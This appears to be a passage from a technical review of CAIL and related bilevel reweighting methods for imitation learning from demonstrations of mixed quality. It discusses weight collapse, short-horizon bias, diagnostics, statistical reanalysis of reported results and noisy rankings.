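$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta h_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta h_j}}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the hypergradient of sample $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate of the weights. If $\eta h_i$ is −0.02 for one sample and −0.01 for another, the first sample's weight grows by 1% per update relative to the second's. After 1,000 updates, the ratio of the first weight to the second has grown by a factor of about 22,000. This growth continues because the hypergradients hardly change while the parameters stay the same.

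The weights can stop changing only when all the samples with nonzero weight have the same hypergradient. Each hypergradient is the dot product of the sample's own gradient with a common vector, which has one entry per model parameter. With $p$ parameters, this vector can generally equalize the hypergradients of at most $p$ samples, so if the weights converge, at most $p$ samples keep any weight. If all the samples' losses have the same curvature, usually only one sample does. Ivanova and Ablin do not prove that the weights always converge, and in some of their simulations the weights oscillated.

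Their regression example shows how warm-starting can harm the result. The training points form two clusters, each with its own linear relation between input and target, and the test points come only from the first cluster. With equal weights, the model is a compromise that fits neither cluster. Exact bilevel optimization weights the points in the first cluster almost equally and gives the second almost no weight, so the model comes close to the correct relation. The warm-started method leaves only a few points with any weight, and its estimate is less accurate. Raising the learning rate of the weights makes the problem worse.

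Ivanova and Ablin repeated the experiment with 500 training points and ordinary gradient descent in place of mirror descent. The weights became sparse again. Between iterations 1,000 and 5,000, they were concentrated on the right cluster but still spread over many points. Training a model to convergence on those weights would have given a good result, but the jointly trained parameters converged only once the weights were sparse.

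A larger test used 8,000 images of handwritten digits, about 90% of them with a wrong label. When the learning rate of the weights was between 0.1 and 100 times that of the parameters, reweighting brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on the 800 correctly labelled images. But training at the lower end of this range took about 1,000 times as long as at the upper end. Below the range, the weights had not moved enough after 12,000 iterations, and accuracy stayed at around 10%. The fastest settings that worked were also close to ones that failed, since far above the range the weight concentrated on fewer and fewer images, in the extreme case just one, and accuracy fell.

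Standard convergence theory for warm-started methods does not rule out convergence to a sparse solution. It requires the weights to be updated more slowly than a limit that nobody can compute in practice. It also guarantees only that the gradient approaches zero, which can happen at a sparse solution.

### How far this applies to CAIL

The analysis applies to CAIL only by analogy. It assumes a strongly convex inner loss and weights that sum to one and are updated by mirror descent. CAIL trains neural networks against each other, and its weights have mean 1 and are updated by plain gradient descent. The limit of $p$ samples also doesn't restrict anything on Reacher, where the discriminator has more than 10,000 parameters and the data contains only 10,000 state-action pairs.

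Whether CAIL's weights concentrate depends partly on how the program normalizes them. Suppose the outer gradient is constant and three samples have alignments of 3, 2 and −1 with it. Under the pseudocode given earlier, which rescales the weights only after each update, they settle at 1.8, 1.2 and 0, so the weights of the helpful samples are proportional to their alignments.

If the program instead differentiates through the rescaling, only samples with above-average alignment gain weight. The average rises as the third sample loses weight, and once the average passes 2, the second sample loses weight too. The weights end at 3, 0 and 0. Zhang and colleagues place the normalization inside the inner loss, where automatic differentiation passes through it by default, so their implementation may be prone to this outcome.

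The ranking loss offers some protection because its gradient is zero once all the ranked pairs are in order, so the weights stop changing. A test loss like Ivanova and Ablin's rarely reaches zero. But even with the ranking loss, a pair can keep the weights changing for the rest of training if the discriminator can't put it in the required order, perhaps because the rater made a mistake.

CAIL has two learning rates, $\alpha$ and $\mu$. Each iteration moves the confidence weights in proportion to $\alpha\mu$ and the network parameters in proportion to $\mu$, so lowering $\mu$ slows both by the same factor, and only $\alpha$ changes how fast the weights move relative to the networks.

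### When one step of lookahead misleads

Even weights that change slowly can move in the wrong direction, because CAIL estimates their effect from a single training step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Online Hyperparameter Meta-Learning with Hypergradient Distillation* that one-step lookahead counts only the effect of the latest step. It treats the current parameters as constants, although they already depend on the weights through all the earlier steps.

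The resulting error is called short-horizon bias, a term Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) coined in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* for methods that tune a learning rate automatically. They tested two learning rate schedules on a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters and noisy gradients. The schedule that minimized the loss after the next step reached a final loss of 63.86, while the one optimized for the loss after 250 steps reached 4.25. The one-step schedule cut the learning rate early, which lowered the loss immediately by damping the noise in steeply curved directions, but the small steps then made little progress in flat directions.

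The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, and neural network training usually has both. Extending the horizon moderately did not remove it. On a small image classifier trained for 20,000 steps, a schedule tuned for 100 steps led to a final training loss over 1,000 times that of a schedule tuned for the full 20,000. Wu, Ren and colleagues suggest large batches and optimizers that even out the curvature as possible remedies.

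CAIL does not learn its learning rate, and fixing the mean weight at 1 keeps the overall size of the weights from acting like one. The relative sizes of the weights can still be biased, as an example from Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, shows. A model with one parameter $\theta$ learns from two data sources:

$$L_{\text{in}}=w\,\frac{\theta^2}{2}+(1-w)\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2},\qquad L_{\text{out}}=\frac{\theta^2}{2}.$$

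The outer loss is the first source's loss, so the best weight is $w=1$. Suppose training starts at $\theta=-10$ with $w=0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1. Both sources pull $\theta$ upward, but the second pulls slightly harder because its minimum is farther away. After one step, more weight on the second source would have brought $\theta$ closer to 0, so the one-step rule lowers $w$. With $w$ held at 0.5, $\theta$ passes 0 only at step 29. If the lookahead is 29 steps or more, the second source has pulled $\theta$ past 0 by the end of it, so the update raises $w$.

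The one-step rule also starts to raise $w$ once $\theta$ is positive, but by then there may be little training left. Das and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of updates, the final $w$ approaches 0 as the starting point moves farther away. Similarly, almost any demonstration can improve a discriminator's ranking early in training, and those with the largest gradients may gain weight whether or not they are good. It is therefore safer to hold all weights at 1 until the discriminator's rapid initial changes are over.

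A longer lookahead reduces the bias but leaves fewer weight updates for the same amount of training. For strongly convex losses and a total of $N$ parameter updates, Das and colleagues prove that the best lookahead grows like $\log N$ with exact gradients and like $\sqrt{N\log N}$ with noisy ones. They also trained an image classifier on ordinary, rotated and wrongly labelled digits, and measured the outer loss on rotated digits. Intermediate lookaheads did best, because short ones gave the rotated source too little weight and very long ones left too few weight updates.

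Their method stores a running sum of gradients for each source. This is practical for three sources, or for CAIL with one weight per demonstrator, but 10,000 separate weights would require 10,000 vectors, each with one entry per discriminator parameter. Differentiating backward through a short stretch of training avoids this. The method in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replays a training segment, which can contain several optimizer steps, and computes the gradient for the data weights over the whole segment. CAIL could do the same with several discriminator steps on stored policy data, although the estimate would still leave out the policy's response.

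### Weights driven by an outer loss alone

*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) directly tests how good weights are when they are learned from an outer loss alone. Its method, ILMAR, learns weights for behavioural cloning and needs no environment runs during training. A discriminator compares two actions in the same state and estimates the probability that the first is better. ILMAR uses it to compare each demonstrated action with the current policy's action. The weight is the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better, or zero if that probability is not above one half. A mediocre demonstration therefore counts as long as it is better than the policy.

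Two losses train the discriminator. For the hand-designed loss, Fan and colleagues assume that expert actions are at least as good as the policy's, and that actions from the data or the policy are at least as good as random ones. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign, so minimizing it as written would teach the reverse order.) The outer loss works much as in CAIL. The policy takes one weighted cloning step, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the updated policy. The gradient passes back through that step to the discriminator.

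Fan and colleagues tested ILMAR on four simulated robots, Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. ILMAR received one known expert trajectory and a large unlabelled mixture. The hardest mixture contained 400 expert trajectories and 1,600 from four weaker policies, chosen to reach roughly 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the best policy's return. The scores below are averages over the robots and five random seeds, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100.

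| What determines the weights | Score on the hardest mixture |
|---|---|
| Outer loss alone | 58.6 |
| Nothing (plain cloning with equal weights) | 71.0 |
| Hand-designed loss alone | 87.8 |
| Both losses | 93.2 |

Learning weights from the outer loss alone scored worse than plain cloning, which uses no weights. Most of the gap came from Humanoid, where it scored 34 and plain cloning scored 77. On the other three robots it came within about three points of plain cloning, but its results varied far more between seeds. On Hopper, for example, the standard deviation of the return was 1,140, compared with 388 for plain cloning.

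The size of the gain from combining the losses is less certain. Most of it comes from Hopper, where results with the hand-designed loss alone varied widely between seeds. Fan and colleagues also chose the relative strength of the two losses by grid search on this same mixture. The returns they list for the combined version average to a score of 92.5, slightly below the printed 93.2. Still, the benefit is probably real, because adding the outer loss to two earlier weighting methods raised both methods' average returns on all four robots.

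Fan and colleagues attribute the failure of the outer loss to unstable optimization. They adapt CAIL's first theorem, including its condition that the inner and outer gradients agree, and argue that the hand-designed loss keeps the gradients aligned by supplying prior knowledge. They did not measure this alignment. Their loss curves support part of the explanation, because training with both losses brought the outer loss lower than training on the outer loss alone. Overfitting to the single expert trajectory is therefore an unlikely cause, since it would have produced a very low outer loss.

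Two details of ILMAR may have made the problem worse. First, when the cutoff at one half sets a pair's weight to zero, the outer loss gives that pair no gradient, so its weight can rise again only through changes elsewhere in the network. The hand-designed loss has no such cutoff. Second, ILMAR trains its discriminator with Adam, which can take full-sized steps even when the outer gradient is weak and noisy. CAIL avoids both problems because a weight of zero still has a hypergradient, and it uses plain gradient descent, which takes small steps when the gradient is small.

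CAIL's weights depend only on an outer loss, and a complete ranking of ten demonstrations contains at most about 22 bits, far less than a full expert trajectory. ILMAR's results suggest giving the weights a second source of guidance. One option is a penalty on $(\beta-1)^2$, which keeps each weight near 1 unless the ranking loss pushes it away. Another is a term that directly rewards a higher average weight for the better demonstration in each ranked pair. Neither paper tests such a term in adversarial imitation.

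### Learning rates on Ant

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Ant, the stable range of $\alpha$, from 0.001 to 100, spanned a factor of 100,000, while that of $\mu$ spanned only a factor of ten. Performance fell above and below each range.

The difference in width fits the roles of the two rates. Adversarial training depends on $\mu$ however the weights change. A very small $\alpha$ leaves the weights near 1, so CAIL is almost identical to plain AIRL. A very large $\alpha$ makes the weights change quickly, as in Ivanova and Ablin's second extreme, but the *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* does not show whether they became sparse.

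The range for $\alpha$ may not carry over to other tasks. The outer gradient tends to grow with the number of wrongly ordered pairs and the length of the ranked demonstrations, which makes the weights change faster. A larger minibatch has the opposite effect because it reduces each sample's share of the inner gradient. One way to allow for these differences is to choose $\alpha$ by how much the weights change per update. If a typical weight changes by 0.01 per update, it takes at least 100 updates to fall from 1 to 0, which gives the discriminator some time to adapt.

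### What to log and which rate to lower

A run can start with $\mu$ near 0.0001, the middle of the stable range on Ant, and all weights fixed at 1. If the discriminator's loss or the policy's behaviour swings widely while the weights are fixed, $\mu$ is the rate to lower, because the weights can't be the cause. Once training is steady, the run can start updating the weights. If training then becomes unstable, $\alpha$ is the first rate to lower, by a factor of ten at a time, because this slows the weights without slowing the networks.

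Three measurements help to diagnose problems. The first is the effective number of samples,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\beta_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\beta_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ for equal weights and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. The weights 1.5, 0.5 and 0.6 from the example with three demonstrations give 2.4. On Reacher, where a fifth of the data comes from the optimal policy, equal weights on that fifth and none elsewhere would give 2,000 out of 10,000. A value far below the plausible amount of good data is a warning sign. It is also worth adding up the weights within each demonstration and applying the formula to the totals, because 2,000 effective pairs could come from 40 complete Reacher demonstrations or from small parts of many more.

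Ivanova and Ablin track the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i w_i\log w_i$, for the same purpose. In their digit experiment, the entropy is 8.99 for equal weights on all 8,000 images and 6.68 for equal weights on the 800 correct ones. Their printed formula for the second case gives 0.90, which would mean that only two or three images had any weight.

Gradient agreement is the cosine of the angle between the outer gradient from the trial step and the inner gradient used in the real update. CAIL already computes both gradients, so measuring their agreement adds almost no computation. In the three-demonstration example, the cosine is −0.24 with equal weights and 0.19 after the weight update. A positive value means that a small enough step using the inner gradient also improves the ranking. When every pair is in order, the outer gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined, so the log should record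 it as missing.

The share of violated pairs is the fraction of ranked pairs that the discriminator puts in the wrong order after the real update. With ten ranked demonstrations, one pair is 2.2% of the total. The log should also list the violated pairs, because a single pair that stays violated throughout training may indicate a ranking error.

The interpretations below follow from the update formulas and from Ivanova and Ablin's results. They are starting points for diagnosis, because Zhang and colleagues do not report these measurements for CAIL.

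| Effective samples | Gradient agreement | Violated pairs | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near $n$ | Mostly negative | Stay high | Weights are too slow | Raise $\alpha$ tenfold |
| Fall steadily to a small number | Positive or missing | Few | Weights are too fast | Restore earlier weights and lower $\alpha$ tenfold |
| Settle at a moderate number | Negative for long periods | Stay high | Imitation and ranking conflict | Check the ranking, then try coarser weights or a longer lookahead |
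| Swing up and down | Changes sign often | Rise and fall | Weights or networks are unstable | Freeze the weights; if the swings continue, lower $\mu$, otherwise lower $\alpha$ |
| Settle at a moderate number | Missing | None | Weights have stopped moving | Test the policy itself |

Restoring earlier weights is possible only if the program saves them regularly. In Ivanova and Ablin's regression, the best weights appeared midway through the run and were then lost. A useful check is to take the weights saved before the effective number of samples collapsed, keep them fixed and train new networks. This also removes any influence that earlier weights left in the old networks. If the new policy is better than the jointly trained one, the weights were good and the old networks had not yet adapted to them.

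## Measured performance and the number of rankings needed

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on Reacher, Ant, a simulated Franka Panda arm and a real UR5e arm. CAIL had the highest average return on all four tasks, although on two of them its lead over the next-best method could be due to chance. On Reacher, two ranked trajectories worked as well as 200, which is hard to explain.

### Data and baselines

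Zhang and colleagues used 200 demonstrations for each task and ranked ten of them. For Reacher and Ant, they trained an agent on the real reward, saved four intermediate policies and the final one, and drew 40 demonstrations from each. For the two arms, they hand-crafted demonstrations whose quality varies continuously from near-optimal to failed. The rankings follow the true return, so they contain none of the errors a human rater would make.

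Seven other methods learned from the same demonstrations. GAIL and AIRL did not use the rankings. T-REX received the same ten ranked demonstrations as CAIL, and 2IWIL and IC-GAIL received the evenly spaced confidences described earlier. D-REX and SSRR generate their own rankings by adding noise to demonstrations and assuming that noisier ones are worse. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt 2IWIL on top of AIRL, so CAIL, 2IWIL and AIRL should differ mainly in how they weight the data.

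### Returns and success rates

The table gives average returns and standard deviations across training runs.

| | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstrations | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 |
| CAIL | −7.8 ± 1.5 | 3,826 ± 940 | −62.9 ± 50.6 | −34.3 ± 1.2 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 ± 3.8 | 3,474 ± 272 | −120.6 ± 122.8 | −52.4 ± 7.2 |
| AIRL | −25.9 ± 2.3 | 3,016 ± 1,029 | −237.0 ± 230.5 | −597.8 ± 752.1 |
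| T-REX | −66.4 ± 21.3 | −1,868 ± 318 | −1,933.9 ± 380.8 | −2,003.7 ± 32.8 |

AIRL is the natural baseline because it is CAIL with equal weights. CAIL closed 84% of the gap between AIRL and the best demonstrations on Reacher, 86% on the simulated arm and 99% on the real arm, but only 46% on Ant.

Jung, Lee and Yoon (2023), in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used CAIL's published code to collect demonstrations and list the returns of their five source policies on Ant as 789, 2,115, 2,947, 3,740 and 4,787. The highest return matches the best return in the CAIL paper to two decimals, so these are almost certainly the policies that supplied CAIL's demonstrations. Their average is 2,876, close to AIRL's 3,016, as expected of a method that imitates the mixture. CAIL's 3,826 is about the level of the second-best policy.

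T-REX did far worse than the worst of these demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ten rankings are too few to learn a reward that generalizes. That may be right, but Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on locomotion tasks with as few as nine ranked trajectories, so unsuitable settings could also explain the poor result.

For the arms, *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* also lists how many of 100 trials reached the target in time without hitting the obstacle:

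| | CAIL | 2IWIL | AIRL | IC-GAIL | GAIL | T-REX, D-REX and SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm | 100 | 100 | 87 | 81 | 31 | 0 |
| Real arm | 100 | 83 | 33 | 7 | 20 | 0 |

On the simulated arm, 2IWIL succeeded as often as CAIL, and its return was lower only because it took longer detours. On the real arm it failed 17 times, probably by running out of time rather than by hitting the obstacle. Moving the obstacle carries a 2,000-point penalty, so 17 collisions in 100 trials would have pushed the average return below −340, and the table shows −52. This assumes that the failure count and the average return come from the same trials.

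Zhang and colleagues also varied the mixture on Reacher. In one test, 20% of the demonstrations were optimal and 80% came from a single weaker policy, whose quality they changed from run to run. In another, they changed the share of optimal demonstrations. CAIL matched or beat the other methods throughout, while the performance of several of them dropped sharply at particular quality levels.

### Which leads are larger than the noise

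Zhang and colleagues report one p-value per task, which is the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if CAIL were no better than the "closest baseline". The p-value is 0.14 for Ant and 0.097 for the simulated arm, both against 2IWIL. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The other two tasks meet it, but the choice of baseline is odd. The text names T-REX as the closest baseline on Reacher and AIRL on the real arm, although 2IWIL's average return is much closer to CAIL's on both. On the real arm, 2IWIL is 18 points behind CAIL and AIRL is 563 behind. "Closest" apparently means the baseline with the highest p-value, which can be a poor method whose results vary a lot.

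The appendix also gives two different numbers of training runs, ten per algorithm in one place and five per task in another. The printed averages and standard deviations are enough to repeat the tests with either number. The table below uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances. The test is one-sided, like the original.

| Task and baseline | Printed p | Ten runs | Five runs |
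|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, T-REX | 0.0000054 | 0.0000054 | 0.002 |
| Reacher, 2IWIL | – | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 |
| Ant, 2IWIL | 0.1405 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Ant, AIRL | – | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| Simulated arm, 2IWIL | 0.0974 | 0.097 | 0.19 |
| Simulated arm, AIRL | – | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| Real arm, AIRL | 0.0209 | 0.021 | 0.085 |
| Real arm, 2IWIL | – | 0.000009 | 0.002 |

Assuming ten runs reproduces all four printed values, so the original calculation used ten. If the true number was five, the method's lead over AIRL on the real arm is no longer significant, but its lead over 2IWIL still is. The tests are rough in either case, because AIRL's standard deviation on the real arm is larger than its average. This suggests a few very bad runs among better ones, and a t-test is unreliable on such data with only ten values.

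CAIL clearly outperforms 2IWIL on Reacher and the real arm, but its advantage on Ant and the simulated arm is unproven. If there were ten runs, the results support an advantage over plain AIRL on all four tasks, though a two-sided test on Ant would give a p-value of 0.083.

The Ant experiment gave a clearer result without optimal demonstrations than with them. After removing the best policy's 40 demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues found that CAIL still had the highest return, with a p-value of 0.0067 against 2IWIL. They show this as a learning curve and do not list the returns. If the source policies are those that Jung and colleagues describe, the remaining demonstrators average a return of about 2,400, and the best of them reaches 3,740.

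### Two ranked trajectories or two hundred

To test how much this performance depends on the rankings, Zhang and colleagues repeated the Reacher experiment with between 1% and 100% of the demonstrations ranked. A ranking of $m$ trajectories contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of comparisons in the outer loss grows much faster than the number of trajectories.

| Ranked trajectories | Pairs | CAIL | 2IWIL | T-REX |
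|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 1 | −8.0 ± 2.4 | −33.5 ± 4.9 | −83.7 ± 18.6 |
| 4 (2%) | 6 | −8.7 ± 3.6 | −34.4 ± 3.2 | −85.8 ± 15.3 |
| 10 (5%) | 45 | −7.3 ± 2.0 | −23.3 ± 4.1 | −82.3 ± 10.2 |
| 20 (10%) | 190 | −8.1 ± 2.9 | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −73.2 ± 21.6 |
| 40 (20%) | 780 | −7.1 ± 1.7 | −24.5 ± 3.0 | −91.8 ± 15.4 |
| 100 (50%) | 4,950 | −7.5 ± 2.3 | −30.0 ± 2.7 | −38.6 ± 35.8 |
| 200 (100%) | 19,900 | −7.8 ± 3.0 | −25.2 ± 6.9 | −27.2 ± 37.2 |

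CAIL shows no trend. Its seven averages differ by less than chance would produce with ten runs each. T-REX improves only once half the demonstrations are ranked, and even then its standard deviation of about 36 means that some runs worked and others failed.

Extra rankings may still help despite the flat line. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from ranking everything is about −2.4 to 2.8 points. CAIL is less than 4 points short of the best demonstrations, so a full ranking could close most of that gap without this experiment detecting it.

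Even with all 200 demonstrations ranked, 2IWIL scores −25.2, about the same as AIRL with no rankings. Much of this is because the ranks were converted to evenly spaced confidences. The best fifth of the data gets an average confidence of 0.9 and the whole dataset averages 0.5, so the optimal policy's demonstrations receive only 36% of the total weight. They would receive 100% if the top fifth were labeled 1 and the rest 0. Wu and colleagues designed 2IWIL for real confidence scores, so part of CAIL's lead over it comes from converting ranks to confidences.

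### Why one pair might be enough

Two ranked trajectories give the outer loss a single comparison, or one bit of information, but CAIL has to set 10,000 weights. The pair may also not be useful. Two trajectories drawn at random come from the same source policy 20% of the time (39 chances in 199), and their order then reflects luck more than skill. In 64% of draws, neither trajectory comes from the best policy.

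CAIL did well in all ten runs with one pair. In a sample of ten values with a standard deviation of 2.4, no value can be more than 6.8 from the average, so the worst run scored at least −14.8, which is 11 points better than AIRL's average. If each run drew its own random pair, there is an 89% chance that at least one run got two trajectories from the same policy and still did well. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they chose the pair. If they used one fixed pair with a clear difference in quality, there would be no such run to explain.

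One possible explanation is that the problem requires far fewer than 10,000 distinct weights. The data comes from five policies, so one good weight per policy would be enough, and even roughly separating the demonstrations that reach the target from those that don't would help a lot.

The discriminator could extend that distinction from one pair to the whole dataset, because unranked samples gain or lose weight depending on which of the two ranked demonstrations they resemble. In all the poor Reacher demonstrations, the arm spins around the centre without reaching the target, so comparing a good demonstration with a spinning one could lower the weights of all the spinning ones. It is harder to see how comparing two spinning demonstrations would do this, since their shared features cancel out in the difference.

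The result is more surprising because the hinge loss has no gradient once the pair is ranked correctly. CAIL performed much better than AIRL, but if AIRL's learned reward ranks the pair correctly from the start, the weights stay at 1 and the two should perform similarly.

The improvement could still come partly from something other than the ranking. CAIL and the AIRL baseline may differ in their training settings, the number of discriminator updates or how the program selects the final policy. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence against this with a plot of the average learned confidence for each of five source policies. Confidence rises with the policy's return, so the weights did reflect quality in that run. But they do not give the number of rankings behind the plot, and it does not show that the weights caused the improvement.

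### The missing controls

A few small experiments would distinguish these explanations, but the CAIL paper and its appendix report none of them. The predictions below are for Reacher, assuming the ranking causes the whole improvement.

| Control | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| CAIL's own program with all weights fixed at 1 | Close to AIRL, about −26 |
| A random order for the ranked set | No better than AIRL on average, with a large spread |
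| The true order reversed | Worse than AIRL |
| The learned weights shuffled among the samples, then new networks trained on them | Close to AIRL |
| AIRL trained only on the top-ranked demonstrations | Worse than CAIL |

The reversed ranking is the most informative of these controls. If CAIL still scored about −8 with every comparison wrong, the ranking could not be the cause of that score. A Reacher run takes about 22 minutes, so ten runs of this control would take less than four hours.

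The last control, imitating only the top-ranked demonstration, is also a practical alternative to CAIL because it needs no bilevel training. Ten demonstrations drawn at random from the 200 include at least one from the best policy 90% of the time, and ranking the ten identifies it. On Ant, Jung and colleagues trained standard methods on only 100 state-action pairs from the expert, a tenth of a full-length trajectory. AIRL scored 3,923 and GAIL 4,198, both above CAIL's 3,826, though the scores are not directly comparable because the networks and training algorithm differ from CAIL's. AIRL also failed on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, scoring −214. Still, this simple method is worth trying before learning any weights.

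### How error falls with more comparisons

Statistical theory gives a rough idea of how many comparisons a ranking method should need. Suppose one of $N$ candidate reward functions orders all trajectories correctly, and the rater makes no mistakes. A candidate that misorders a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all pairs agrees with $n$ independent random comparisons with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that, with probability $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits the comparisons satisfies

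$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The error bound is therefore proportional to $1/n$. For Reacher, suppose the candidates are the 120 possible orders of the five source policies, and only pairs from different policies are compared. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $7.8/n$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes 78 comparisons. With only one comparison, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't limit the error.

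Ten ranked trajectories give 45 pairs, but these aren't independent comparisons because they reuse the same trajectories. At most five pairs can be chosen with no trajectory in common. The bound also grows with the flexibility of the reward function. A network with 10,000 parameters, each limited to two values, would need about 69,000 comparisons for the same guarantee. Real networks usually do much better than such worst-case bounds, but the bounds show that the number of comparisons can't explain CAIL's result with one pair. The explanation must lie in the structure of the data or in the rest of the program.

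Choosing trajectories deliberately is far more efficient than drawing them at random. Ranking one typical trajectory from each of the five policies rules out 119 of the 120 candidates, and takes at most seven comparisons.

Rater errors slow the learning down. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one trajectory beats another with probability $p$, the score gap estimated from $n$ votes on that pair has a standard error of about

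$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For a true gap of 1, $p$ is 0.73, and about 20 votes bring the standard error down to 0.5. Reducing it to 0.25 takes about 81 votes in total. The error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and for a reward with $d$ adjustable features it scales roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

The variety of the ranked trajectories matters as well as their number. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tested a reward-learning method, Bayesian REX, on 100 random grid worlds with four features each. One experiment compared only optimal demonstrations with random ones. As the number of optimal demonstrations increased, the loss in policy quality fell from 0.051 to 0.034 and then stayed there, which suggests ranking trajectories of several quality levels. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and uses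 no rankings, did better on the same data.

### When the ranking contains errors

With only one ranked pair, there are no other rankings to offset a mistake. At the 17% error rate that Shah and colleagues measured for comparisons of city distances, about one run in six would train on a reversed ranking. Asking three people and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate to about 8%, if their errors are independent.

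A longer ranking dilutes individual errors. With ten trajectories, swapping two neighbours reverses one pair of 45, while placing the worst trajectory at the top reverses nine. But the choice of loss determines whether correct comparisons can outweigh the wrong ones. Let $z$ be the amount by which the learned reward scores the truly better trajectory above the worse one, and let $q$ be the probability that the rater swaps them. Ignoring its small rounded corner, CAIL's hinge has the expected value

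$$\mathbb{E}[\text{RK}]=\begin{cases}(1-q)\,|z| & z<0\\ q\,z & z>0\end{cases}$$

For any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, this is smallest at $z=0$. Averaged over many comparisons, some of them wrong, the hinge loss is therefore lowest when the two trajectories tie. Minimising it shrinks a correct gap, which it would leave unchanged if the labels were perfect.

The logistic loss does not have this problem. Its expected value is smallest at $z=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which for an error rate of $q=0.2$ is a gap of about 1.4 in the right direction. Ghosh and Lan's result on symmetric losses leads to another solution, the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^z)$. Its values for $z$ and $-z$ sum to 1, so the expected gradient under random swaps is exactly $1-2q$ times the gradient without errors. At $q=0.2$, the gradient keeps its direction and 60% of its length.

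The shorter gradient makes learning slower. Ghosh and Lan prove a convergence rate in which noise contributes a factor of $\hat\sigma/(1-\eta)$. The probability that a random label replaces the true one is $\eta$, which equals $2q$ when there are two possible labels. The variation between minibatches is measured by $\hat\sigma$, and label errors increase it. Their theorem sets the network's learning rate in proportion to $1/T$, as the CAIL and Meta-Weight-Net proofs do, so its convergence rate has the same weakness. The result about the gradient's direction does not depend on that choice. In Ghosh and Lan's image classification experiments, a symmetric outer loss with noisy labels performed about as well as the original method with clean ones.

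All of this assumes that errors are random. If a rater consistently prefers fast movements to safe ones, the errors are systematic, and neither more comparisons nor a symmetric loss will remove them.

### A rerun on very small datasets

Jung and colleagues also tested CAIL on five simulated robots, using data that was 25%, 50% or 75% optimal. They report that CAIL did not outperform 2IWIL or RIL-CO, another method for imperfect demonstrations, on any of the five robots, and that its training was unstable because it updates the weights and the policy together.

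Their results for Ant do not quite fit this summary. Their method improved on 2IWIL by an average of 288% and on CAIL by 208%, so if both averages cover the same mixtures, CAIL's return was roughly 1.26 times that of 2IWIL. The summary can still be correct if it means that CAIL never beat both rivals at once.

However, this experiment is a poor test of CAIL as Zhang and colleagues used it. The datasets contained 100 state-action pairs for three of the robots and 20 for the other two, compared with up to 200,000 in the original Ant experiment. Each dataset was shorter than one full-length trajectory, but CAIL's outer loss compares whole trajectories. Jung and colleagues suggest this is why the results were weak. They also averaged over only three runs. The rerun does show that CAIL is unsuitable when the data consists of a few isolated state-action pairs.

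Fan and colleagues built ILMAR on CAIL's code, but ILMAR's outer loss uses no ranking, so their work adds no evidence on CAIL's rankings. Pan and colleagues compare the properties of their 2026 method with those of eight earlier methods, but do not include CAIL.

### How many trajectories to rank, and which

Ten ranked trajectories are a reasonable start for a dataset like those in the CAIL experiments. Two were enough on Reacher, but that was a single task with five distinct quality levels and error-free labels. Ranking ten also takes little work, since a rater who inserts each new trajectory into the existing order by binary search needs at most 25 comparisons to obtain all 45 pairs. Ranking 20 takes at most 69 comparisons and gives 190 pairs.

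Which trajectories are ranked probably matters more than whether there are ten or 20. Ten trajectories drawn at random from the Reacher data include all five source policies only 54% of the time. When the designer knows who recorded each demonstration, taking one or two from every demonstrator guarantees coverage. Otherwise, the designer can skim the recordings to identify the main types of behaviour. The ranked set should contain every type, including the typical failures. For the robot arm, that means short paths, detours, missed platforms and collisions. If all ten trajectories were short paths and collisions, the outer loss would contain no direct information about detours.

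Trajectories that differ clearly in quality are more useful to rank than near-ties, which raters often get wrong. But the set should also include some medium-quality trajectories, so that the learned reward has to do more than separate the best from the worst. The ranked trajectories should start from similar situations, so that different starting points do not distort the order. With human raters, it is worth getting second opinions on the pairs they found difficult and replacing the hinge loss with the logistic or sigmoid loss.

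A designer can test whether ten ranked trajectories are enough for a new task by training on each of two different ranked sets of five, then on all ten, with several random seeds each, and comparing the policies' behaviour. If the results depend strongly on which five trajectories the rater ranked, more rankings are likely to help. If all three sets give similar policies, the designer can train again with the order reversed to check whether the rankings have any effect.

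## How the ranking loss can fall while the policy stays poor

Zhang and colleagues could judge CAIL's policies by their true returns because they had the real reward. On a new task, the designer lacks that reward and can monitor only the outer loss, which measures how well the learned reward ranks a few previously recorded demonstrations. That loss can fall to zero while the policy's true return stays low, a failure called gaming the outer signal.

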